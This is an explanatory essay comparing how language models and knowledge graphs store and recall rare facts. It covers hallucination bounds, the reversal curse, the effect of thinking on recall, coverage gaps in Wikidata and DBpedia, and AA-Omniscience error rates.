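Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them correct, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, is that the chance of the next item being new equals the share of items in the sample that appear only once. So if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of questions will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. For those questions, the model can only guess among 365 possible dates, of which one is right.

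The argument therefore uses the birthdays seen once only to estimate how many were never seen. It would still hold if the model remembered all 20 million perfectly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to cover questions and answers of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{wrong-answer share} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

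$N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the number of one-off facts divided by $N$, and $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. If $W$ varies between questions, the smallest value applies. In the example, $s$ is 20%, and the next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18% minus $\delta$. With only 1 million training examples, the third term would be almost 12 points and the bound would fall below 8%. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that 20% one-off facts means at least 20% errors, leaves out these corrections.

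The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur, just as a calibrated forecaster sees rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of it. To calculate $\delta$, Kalai and colleagues compare how often all the responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/W$ occur in its output and in the training text. Training a model to predict text should make this difference small, because a model with a large difference could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

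A model can get around the bound by abstaining. If it answered "I don't know" whenever it was asked about someone new, it would make no errors on those questions. But the training text in the example always gives the birthday, so the model's output would no longer match it. This mismatch would raise $\delta$ to about 20%, which would lower the bound to zero. More abstentions in the training text would also lower the bound, because they count towards $N$ but never as one-off facts.

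The proof applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text, so it does not show that every chatbot must give wrong answers. Later training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers, who want high benchmark scores, have therefore not done enough to train models to abstain. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

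The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each question has a single correct answer, and that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. The last assumption suits birthdays better than facts such as nationality, which a model can often guess from a name. Kalai and Vempala's original version also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely to come up than the others. Without this assumption, one error term grows with the size of the training text, so the bound eventually guarantees nothing, as *Innovation* (2026) points out.

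Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if it appears more than once in its training data. BLOOM's poor results on questions with about ten relevant documents therefore need another explanation. Some of those documents did not contain the answer, and a fact seen so few times is probably stored weakly and easily overwritten.

### The reversal curse

A model can also store a fact in a form it can't use to answer questions. In one version of the biography experiment, the model repeatedly read a single biography of each person, always in the same words, and still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models trained this way could complete the original sentences but answer almost no questions about them, even after training on questions about other people. Models that had read many wordings could answer such questions.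 This particularly affects rare facts, because the few pages that mention one may all have copied the same sentence.

Word order matters too, because a model trained on "A is B" may fail when the question starts from B. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on statements about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. When the statements had the form "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, it gave the description from the name 50% of the time but never the name from the description. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one from the same set. However, models could easily reverse a statement that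 was in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 may sometimes have declined to answer for privacy reasons, but Llama models that had not been trained to decline showed the same pattern.

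This makes the reversal curse largely a long-tail problem. Most texts that mention Pfeiffer are presumably about Cruise and tend to name him first. When an obscure person appears mainly in texts about a famous one, a question that starts from the obscure person reverses the order in which those texts usually name the two.

A knowledge graph does not have this difficulty, because the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) answers both the query (Tom Cruise, mother, ?) and the query (?, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), as long as entity linking has found the right Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

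The difference comes largely from how language models learn. A standard model learns only to continue text, so a sentence that mentions Cruise before Pfeiffer teaches it to produce "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" but does little for the other direction. GLM, which learns by filling in gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversed questions in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training a model on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with the names left intact.

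Learning facts in both directions takes more of a model's capacity, though. When Lu and colleagues trained a model with 41 million parameters on company facts in both directions, the share it could reproduce fell to less than half of the share with one direction. The model did no better than when the reversed facts were about different companies, so it seems to have stored the two directions as separate facts. By the rough calculation above, storing Wikidata's statements in both directions would take about 45 billion parameters at 2 bits each, twice as many as storing them in one.

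The gap has narrowed in newer models, to 9 percentage points for GPT-5 without thinking in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues argue that the remaining gap is a failure of recall and that models do store the link in both directions, because reversed questions were no harder in multiple choice. But the multiple-choice results don't show that the reverse link exists, because models could be answering by using the original one. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, the model can check where Oasis played its first gig. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of the team's 104 comparisons.

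### How thinking helps recall

Thinking can help a model remember a fact such as the name of a king, but the reason is less obvious than for a mathematics problem, which has steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off and two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Nearly all the questions asked for a single fact. Thinking helped no more with the few complex questions than with the simple ones, so breaking a question into steps was probably not the main benefit.

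The team collected 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was correct. Thinking increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Thinking must therefore do more than favour answers the model would already have given fairly often.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Each token a model generates before answering gives it another pass through its network. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on the first set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the second. Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% in another comparison. If those figures are comparable, meaningless text provides most of the gain when the model has only one attempt. Real thinking was clearly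 better when the model had many attempts, and very long filler gave worse results.

The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from the model's thinking, removed the one that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when given meaningless text instead. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts worked considerably better than filler of similar length. A list of earlier kings probably resembles the text the model learned the answer from, much like the passages WikiProfile uses to test encoding.

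The model can also get these related facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search tool. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this gap could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question, but some of it may be noise, because a question needed only ten answers of each kind to be included. Keeping only the answers with true supporting facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. That would require a way to check the facts, and a system with a search tool could look up the answer instead.

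In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, though they don't need that instruction for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall. Better training in recall may therefore help models produce some rare facts they now miss, without a larger model or more text.

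## How many rare facts does a knowledge graph hold?

A knowledge graph can return any fact it contains, however obscure the subject, but no reliable figure exists for the share of rare facts that any general graph contains. Coverage is close to complete in some areas where someone has imported an official list or a specialist database, and patchy almost everywhere else. Much of what people write about obscure subjects also doesn't fit into triples.

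### Benchmarks that favour the graph

The best-known tests of rare facts can't measure a graph's coverage because their questions are drawn from databases of facts, so no question covers a fact the databases lack. In both Head-to-Tail and PopQA, the correct answer is the database's own entry. A program that looked up each question in its source database would therefore score nearly 100%, losing marks only when it picked the wrong entity. GPT-4's 19% on tail questions measures how much of the databases' content the model could reproduce.

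Suppose there are 100 facts about a village. A graph contains 10 of them, and a language model can produce 15, including 3 of the graph's 10. A benchmark made from the graph would score the graph at 100% and the model at 30%, even though the model can produce more facts than the graph contains.

Sun and colleagues write that knowledge graphs contain little about long-tail entities and that language models contain even less. Their results support the claim about language models only for facts in the study's databases, and do not test the claim about knowledge graphs.

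### Facts that must exist

The simplest way to check coverage is to look for facts that must exist for everyone. Every person has a place of birth, so if the graph doesn't list one, a fact is definitely missing. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) reported that in October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase, then the largest open knowledge graph, had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality. Yet Freebase averaged 16 facts per entity, with about 637 million facts on 40 million entities, so a graph with a respectable average can still lack the most basic information.

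Dong and colleagues at Google attributed this to how people had built graphs until then. Volunteers and imports from sources such as Wikipedia tend to supply "frequently mentioned properties of frequently mentioned entities". The team's alternative, Knowledge Vault, used software to extract triples from web pages. It produced 271 million triples that it rated at least 90% likely to be true, and about a third of those were not in Freebase. The web therefore contained tens of millions of facts that fitted Freebase's schema but nobody had entered.

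Wikidata had similar gaps in its early years. In 2016, it recorded the father of only 2% of its people, according to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016). This relation is probably harder to fill than most because Wikidata's data model normally requires the object of a triple to have its own entry. A minor footballer's home town usually has one, but the footballer's father usually doesn't.

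More recent figures show better coverage, though it is still far from complete. Version 4.6 of YAGO, a graph derived largely from Wikidata, has 10.6 million facts about people's gender, 7.4 million about their birth dates and 5.7 million about their nationality. If nearly everyone in it has exactly one recorded gender, about 30% of people have no recorded birth date and at least 46% have no recorded nationality, probably more because some people have two. Some of the missing birth dates may never have been published.

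Wikidata has roughly 14 statements per item, based on its 1.65 billion statements in early 2025 and the more than 120 million items that *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026) gives for early 2026. Nearly a fifth of those statements only record that one scholarly paper cites another. YAGO, which keeps just 155 relations, averages 4.25 facts per entity, not counting names.

### Estimating how much is missing

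Most gaps are harder to spot than a missing birthplace. If Wikidata lists 5,322 waterfalls, nothing in the list indicates how many it lacks.

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, measure a graph's coverage separately for each query by comparing it with an imaginary ideal graph that contains every true statement. If Marie Curie received 37 awards and a graph lists two of them, its coverage of her awards is 5.4%. This works only where people can agree on what the ideal graph would contain, as they can for places of birth but not for hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, for example, but it is unclear whether going for walks should also count as a hobby. A single coverage figure for all knowledge is therefore impossible even in principle.

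Researchers can estimate how many members a well-defined class has with a method that ecologists use to count animals. In the survey's example, a biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish she catches have marks. The seven marked fish should then be about 40% of the pond's population, which gives an estimate of 17 or 18 fish.

This doesn't work directly on a graph, because a second sample from the same graph contains only things the graph already has. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, got around this by treating each edit to Wikidata as a sighting of something in the real world. For a class such as lighthouses, the basic version of their method goes as follows:

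1. Divide Wikidata's edit history into periods of 30 days.
2. In each period, note every lighthouse that appears as the subject or object of an edited statement. Several edits to one lighthouse in the same period count as one sighting.
3. Add up the sightings from all periods to get $n$, and count the lighthouses with only one sighting, $f_1$.
4. Take the number of lighthouses now in Wikidata, $D$, and calculate the estimated true number:

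$$\hat N = \frac{D}{1 - f_1/n}.$$

Wikidata has 800 lighthouses, with 2,000 sightings in total and 400 lighthouses seen only once. As in the birthday example, the share of one-off sightings gives the chance that the next one would be new, which here is $400 / 2{,}000 = 0.2$. The 800 lighthouses are therefore taken to be 80% of the total, so the estimated total is $800 / 0.8 = 1{,}000$ and an estimated 200 are missing.

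The formula assumes that the class has a fixed size and that editors are equally likely to edit any member. The second assumption is doubtful for the long tail, since a famous lighthouse attracts more edits than an obscure one. Bulk imports temporarily push the estimate too high because they add many items with only one sighting so far.

Luggen and colleagues compared Wikidata in 2018 with outside counts for eight classes. The table shows six, omitting volcanoes and hospitals because the outside counts seem to cover only active volcanoes and European hospitals. The last column is approximate and is based on how far, on average, the basic estimate exceeded Wikidata's own count in the final four months.

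| Class | In Wikidata | Outside count | Missing, by outside count | Missing, by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Paintings by Van Gogh | 848 | 864 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 10% | 10% |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 22% | 4% |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 32% | 2% |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 56% | 25% |

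The estimate is about right for skyscrapers and badly wrong for cathedrals. Editors had evidently kept returning to the same 63 cathedrals, so few had only one sighting, and the other 30 did not appear in the edit history at all. The outside total for mountains is rough, as Luggen and colleagues acknowledge, but the estimate still accounted for less than half of the missing ones. The method is likely to underestimate the total whenever editors rarely think about the missing items, which makes it least reliable in the long tail.

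A more elaborate version allows for some members of a class attracting more edits than others. Its estimate for the number of video game consoles was about twice Wikidata's count, far above the true figure. Razniewski and colleagues recommend statistical methods like these only as a last resort. They suggest first looking for a stated total, such as a Wikipedia sentence giving the number of prizewinners, and comparing it with the number in the graph.

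### Gaps by gender, region and language

Less than 22% of Wikidata's items represent women, according to *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on the graph's gaps. The figure is presumably a share of the items about people, since so many other items are about papers, places and species. It can't show how much of the imbalance comes from Wikidata's editors and how much from the books and databases they rely on, which also cover men more than women.

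The review found only one study of whether Wikidata favours recent people and events. The study found that it does, but judging by people's birth dates, the bias was weaker than in graphs that rely on Wikipedia. This may be partly because Wikidata imports data from library catalogues, which list many long-dead authors.

The clearest regional figures are old and concern Freebase. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographic Knowledge in Freebase* (2014) found that the United States accounted for more than 45% of the graph's place names, though it has less than 5% of the world's people. Europe accounted for another third. Freebase had far more place names for Massachusetts than for all of China. Wikidata may be less uneven, at least for administrative areas. One of Luggen and colleagues' estimates suggested that its lists of Chinese districts and of villages in Burkina Faso were complete by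 2018, although the Mexican cathedrals show how misleading such estimates can be.

A triple is the same in every language, but a program needs a name to link a question to the right entity. YAGO has 334 million labels for its 39 million entities, or about 8.5 each, while Wikipedia exists in more than 300 languages. The average must be lower for obscure entities if editors translate the names of famous ones first. A question in Yoruba about a Nigerian village may fail if the village has no Yoruba label, even if the graph contains the answer.

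### Which rare facts graphs hold well

Luggen and colleagues also picked ten classes at random from those that looked complete in Wikidata and ten from those that looked incomplete. The first group included the communes of France, the townships of Indiana, supernovas and Philippine television series. The second included waterfalls, local museums, hydroelectric power stations and red telephone boxes.

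The difference probably arises because governments and astronomers keep official lists of townships and supernovas, which somebody can import in one go, while waterfalls have no comparable world register. Fame does not explain it, since few people could name a single township in Indiana. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *QA Is the New KR*, argue that people have built most broad knowledge graphs this way, by combining whatever data was available without first asking what users wanted to know. Farda Sarbas (2024) likewise found that Wikidata's content is unevenly spread across subjects, and that automated editing programs have been active since the project began.

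As a result, graphs can be very good on films, species, genes, scholarly papers and administrative places, which all have specialist databases. Importing a fact about an obscure beetle from such a database is no harder than importing one about the tiger.

Even for these subjects, a general graph may hold only part of what the specialist database holds. The Microsoft Academic Graph, one of the sources for Head-to-Tail, listed about 260 million scholarly articles from 2020 or earlier, more than twice the number of items of all kinds in Wikidata. If a third of Wikidata's items are articles, it has about 40 million, or about 15% of the Microsoft Academic Graph's number. The specialist database is therefore the better source for facts about an obscure paper, if it is available. Wikidata cannot import everything, because its query service already has trouble handling the graph's current size.

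A knowledge graph can have a suitable relation in its schema and still lack most of the facts. In February 2020, one knowledge graph listed 1,629 marathon runners but only 18 best times (Weikum, 2021). It also listed 3,195 car models but gave the driving range of only four and the engine power of none. These facts would fit into triples, and sports bodies and carmakers publish them, so they were missing only because nobody had imported them.

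### What does not fit into triples

Other facts are missing because the schema can't express them. Razniewski and colleagues describe a study in which software extracted simple statements from the text of English Wikipedia and researchers looked for them in DBpedia. They found 18% of the statements fully present, 23% partly present and 59% absent. DBpedia's schema couldn't express 42% of all the statements, even partly. That leaves 17% that were absent although DBpedia could have expressed them at least in part. The schema therefore accounted for more of the absent statements than gaps in the data did, even though DBpedia is made from Wikipedia. Some of the statements the schema couldn't express were presumably too trivial or vague to be worth storing.

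The number of relations also varies greatly between graphs. Another study in the survey took 163 relations from a few Wikipedia articles and found that popular graphs had equivalents for 13 to 126 of them.

Events are hard to store as triples because they usually involve more than two things. The question "Who plays Kitty in *Tipping the Velvet*?", one of Chen and colleagues' examples, involves an actor, a character and a television series. A plain triple can link the actor to the series but leaves out the character. Wikidata handles this with qualifiers attached to a statement, which is also how it records that Einstein's German citizenship ended in 1933. It can also hold two conflicting dates of birth, each with its own source. But editors have to add these details by hand or find a database that includes them, and a program that reads only the basic triple will miss them.

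Reasons and judgements are even harder to store in a knowledge graph. Razniewski and colleagues note that Wikidata works well for calculating the average age of US senators but badly for judging how well they govern. A graph might record when a village's railway station closed, but explaining why would usually take a paragraph of text.

Graphs also contain very few negative facts. Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize, but a graph that follows the open-world assumption doesn't imply this by leaving the prize out. Editors could add such statements one at a time, but they would have to choose the interesting ones, because the number of things Hawking did not do is practically unlimited. Software can propose candidates by comparing similar people. In one evaluation described in the survey, 81% of the negative statements produced this way were correct.

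Gaps in the tail can make even answers about famous subjects wrong. To find the astronomer who discovered the most planets, a query has to count every astronomer's discoveries. If the record-holder is missing, the query returns somebody else without any warning. Questions with "first", "most" or "how many" all carry this risk, because a single missing entry can change the answer.

### Questions that people wrote without a graph

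A fairer test of coverage uses questions that people wrote without looking at a graph, such as the real Google searches in Natural Questions. In *Investigating the Effect of Background Knowledge on Natural Questions*, Balachandran, Dhingra and colleagues selected the questions where a path in a graph connects something in the question to the answer. Chen and colleagues report that fewer than 7,000 of the 307,000 training questions, or about 2%, qualified as likely to be answerable from Wikidata.

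They give a similar figure for WebQuestions. Its makers collected 100,000 questions from Google's search suggestions, each of which began with a question word and mentioned exactly one entity. The makers then asked paid workers to answer each question from that entity's Freebase page, and the final set contains fewer than 7,000 of them.

Both figures underestimate coverage. Only about 40% of the answers in Natural Questions are entities of the kind that graphs list, and an automatic search for paths will miss some answers that the graph contains. WebQuestions also excludes questions on which its workers disagreed.

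Tests of complete question-answering systems give higher figures. On four popular sets of general questions, systems that relied on graphs answered 26% to 43% correctly, compared with 45% to 62% for systems that relied on text, according to Razniewski and colleagues. On more complex questions, the ranges were 10% to 19% for graphs and 18% to 36% for text. A system can fail to find an answer that its graph contains, so the graphs' coverage was probably higher than these scores. The systems are also several years old, and better software would raise the scores for both graphs and text.

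Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of questions matters. They compared FILM, a system that draws on triples, with their own system, which draws on millions of question-and-answer pairs that software generated from Wikipedia. FILM scored 80% and their system 61% on questions selected because they matched Wikidata statements about popular entities. FILM scored only 29% on TriviaQA, a set of questions by quiz enthusiasts, while their system scored 53%. The two systems differ in other ways, but the reversal is what one would expect if the first set of questions had the same flaw as Head-to-Tail.

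Coverage has improved over time. Razniewski and Das (2020), in *Structured Knowledge*, took questions from the logs of three search engines and had people work out the earliest date at which each one could have been answered from Wikidata or DBpedia. The question of where *The Italian Job* was filmed, for example, became answerable from Wikidata in October 2015. The number of answerable questions grew steadily up to 2020, with only a slight slowdown towards the end.

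All these question sets are mainly about things that many people want to know. There is no equivalent test of whether a graph contains the answers to people's questions about obscure villages or minor novelists, and such a test would probably give lower figures. The survey describes experiments on YAGO and Wikidata in which subjects with long Wikipedia articles usually had complete entries. Many less popular subjects did too, but researchers could not assume that they would.

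### Do graphs recall rare facts better?

Graphs recall rare facts better than language models, as long as the graph contains the fact. Once entity linking has found the right entry, a query returns the mayor of an obscure village as reliably as the mayor of Paris. But when Gemini 3 Pro answered without thinking, its recall failed for more than a third of the rare WikiProfile facts it had encoded.

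But a graph must also contain a fact to answer a question about it. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could encode and recall nearly 80% of WikiProfile's rare facts, so a graph with perfect recall would need to contain nearly 80% of them to do as well. DBpedia fully contained only 18% of the statements in the Wikipedia study. WikiProfile's facts have short, definite answers, so DBpedia probably covers well over 18% of them, but it is unlikely to reach 80%. The best language models can therefore probably answer more questions than DBpedia can about facts in the text of Wikipedia articles, even little-read ones.

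The advantage shifts to graphs for entities that have a database entry and little else. GPT-4 correctly answered only 10.9% of questions about tail films. Newer models would do better, but a graph that has imported a film's credits can return all of them. Neither store helps much with a fact that appears only in a parish newsletter, unless somebody adds it to the graph or the newsletter appears often enough in a model's training text.

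## How often is each wrong, and can the user tell?

In early November 2026, two of the best language models gave wrong answers to about 5% and 22% of the questions in a hard specialist test. People who checked samples of two knowledge graphs by hand in 2007 and 2013 found problems in about 5% and 12% of the facts. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which store is more accurate. The two stores differ more clearly when a fact is missing, because a graph normally returns nothing, while a model may give a false answer that looks just like a correct one.

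### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures their factual knowledge with a test called AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the first version. Software based on a language model drafted questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. One draft question was which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases did, so the software narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council case. The team also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult. For version 1.1, the company removed questions that had become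 too easy, corrected others and added new ones.

The questions are meant for experts, and nobody sorted them by the popularity of their subjects. One asks which error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property. The fact is obscure, but millions of people use JavaScript, so the question would not count as long-tail by that measure. The test shows how models behave near the limits of their knowledge. It overstates how often they are wrong about everyday matters and gives little evidence about villages or minor novelists in particular.

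The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then grades the response. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking counts as an abstention. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, then

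$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect one subtracts a point, and anything else leaves the total unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate counts partly correct answers as not correct, so they lower the rate as abstentions do.

### Knowing more and being wrong more often

In early November 2026, a different model led each measure on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

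These figures are enough to work out how often the first two models were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and subtracting its wrong answers left 46, so 22% of its responses were wrong. Since 32% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate was 22 out of 32, or about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon the calculation runs the other way. If its accuracy is $c$ percent, its wrong answers are 11% of the remaining $100 - c$, so

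$$c - 0.11\,(100 - c) = 54,$$

which gives an accuracy of about 59% and a wrong-answer share of about 5%.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly correct or no answer | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Correct share of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |

(Rounding makes one column add up to 101%.)

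Claude Fable 5.1 produced more of the facts, but about one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore more reliable for someone who can't check the answers.

Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 4%, and it was wrong on at most 4% of the questions. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been much above 46. Together with the low hallucination rate, that means the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

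Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ times as much as a right answer is worth. A model that has a probability $q$ of being right should then answer only if

$$q > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

The net score sets $k$ at 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With the figures in the table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if $k$ is below about 0.5, as it might be for someone collecting ideas to check later. Kalai and colleagues, who proved that base models must make some errors on facts seen once, suggest that benchmark instructions should state how confident a model must be to answer, so that it can adjust how readily it does so.

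A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model's answers trustworthy, though. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right, with a rate of 26%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%, which gave Haiku the better net score. But if we count only answers that were right or wrong, both models were right somewhat over 40% of the time. Haiku's abstentions spared its users many wrong answers, but the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's.

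Models have improved a great deal since then. In that first round, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question, and the best scored 4.8. A year later the top score was 54, even though the company had removed the easy questions.

Some of the improvement came from better judgement about when to answer. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The company's report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributes part of that model's rise in the company's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. So a model can abstain more without losing correct answers, as long as it abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

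Claude Fable 5.1 answered more readily than Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy on the earlier set rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Guessing raises the net score only if more than half the guesses are right. About half of the extra answers were right, so the score stayed level.

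Anthropic's safety filters can pass a flagged question to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. The Claude Fable scores therefore describe the service a customer gets, which is not quite the same as what one model's weights contain.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both presumably exceed 68%, unless that ranking leaves out older models such as Claude Fable 5.1. Higher accuracy doesn't show that either model is wrong less often. Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) attributes its small lead over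 Gemini 4 Carbon in overall ability to office work, visual reasoning and coding, so Neon may not differ much from Carbon as a store of facts.

An average across 42 topics can also hide large differences between fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 first in business, and xAI's Grok 4 first in health and science.

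### Spotting a model's mistakes

A user cannot reliably tell from the wording of a closed-book answer whether it is wrong. The model generates a false date of birth in the same way as a true one, and usually in the same tone. An abstention is a useful signal, but it does not help the user judge the answers the model does give.

Asking a model the same question again can expose a guess. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At 0, a model would nearly always choose the most probable word. Artificial Analysis generally runs reasoning models at 0.6. If several answers have similar probabilities, repeating the question will tend to produce different ones, like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Jackson and colleagues found that overall scores hardly changed when they ran some models ten times, but individual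 answers can change between runs even when the average is steady.

A user can also check an answer by rewording the question. Rewording made no significant difference to average scores in WikiProfile, but a model can still answer one wording of a particular question correctly and fail on another.

Agreement between a model's answers is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. GPT-4 could easily repeat a mistake like its confusion of the two novels called *Choke* every time it is asked. Many obscure people and works share a name with something better known, so these consistent errors are probably common for rare facts.

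Asking a closed-book model for its source does not help much either, because the model generates the reference in the same way as the answer and may invent both.

### Error rates in graphs

The best-known accuracy figure for a knowledge graph is for the first version of YAGO, which Suchanek, Kasneci and Weikum built from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words. They reported in 2007 that thirteen judges had checked 5,200 randomly selected facts, each alongside an extract from the relevant Wikipedia page, and found about 95% of them correct.

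The judges checked YAGO against Wikipedia, so they counted a fact as correct if the software had copied it faithfully, even when the article was wrong. The 5% therefore measures extraction errors, and the share of false facts was probably higher. It is also weak evidence about today's YAGO, which takes most of its facts from Wikidata.

For DBpedia, the standard study is *User-driven Quality Evaluation of DBpedia* (Zaveri, Kontokostas and colleagues, 2013). Its 58 volunteers checked 521 entries triple by triple and found a problem with 11.93% of the triples. Fewer than 12% of the triples were false, because the 17 categories of problem included broken links and irrelevant information, both among the most common, as well as wrongly extracted values. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of triples suggests, since one badly formatted infobox can cause errors in a dozen triples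 in the same entry.

There is no similarly well-known error rate for Wikidata. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) examined statements that editors had permanently removed or marked as deprecated, and statements that broke Wikidata's own rules. These point to weak areas, such as duplicate entries and confused classes, but they can't give an error rate because they miss false statements that nobody has noticed.

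Even a large random sample of Wikidata would be hard to interpret. It would include so many citations between papers that the result would depend heavily on the quality of a few bibliographic databases. Someone asking about a village would need a sample of statements about villages, ideally including obscure ones.

Graphs that software extracts from ordinary web pages probably contain more errors than any of these. Even if Knowledge Vault's confidence estimates were accurate, up to a tenth of the triples it rated at least 90% likely to be true could have been false.

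### How errors get into a graph

Some of the most confusing errors come from merging the records of two people. Kew Gardens had two successive curators named John Smith, both botanists who died in 1888. A program that matches library records by name, profession and year of death could easily attach the younger man's books to the older man's entry. Each fact in the merged entry would be true of one of the two men, so a reader who checked a single fact against its source might find nothing wrong. Such mistakes are more likely with obscure people, because there is less information to tell them apart.

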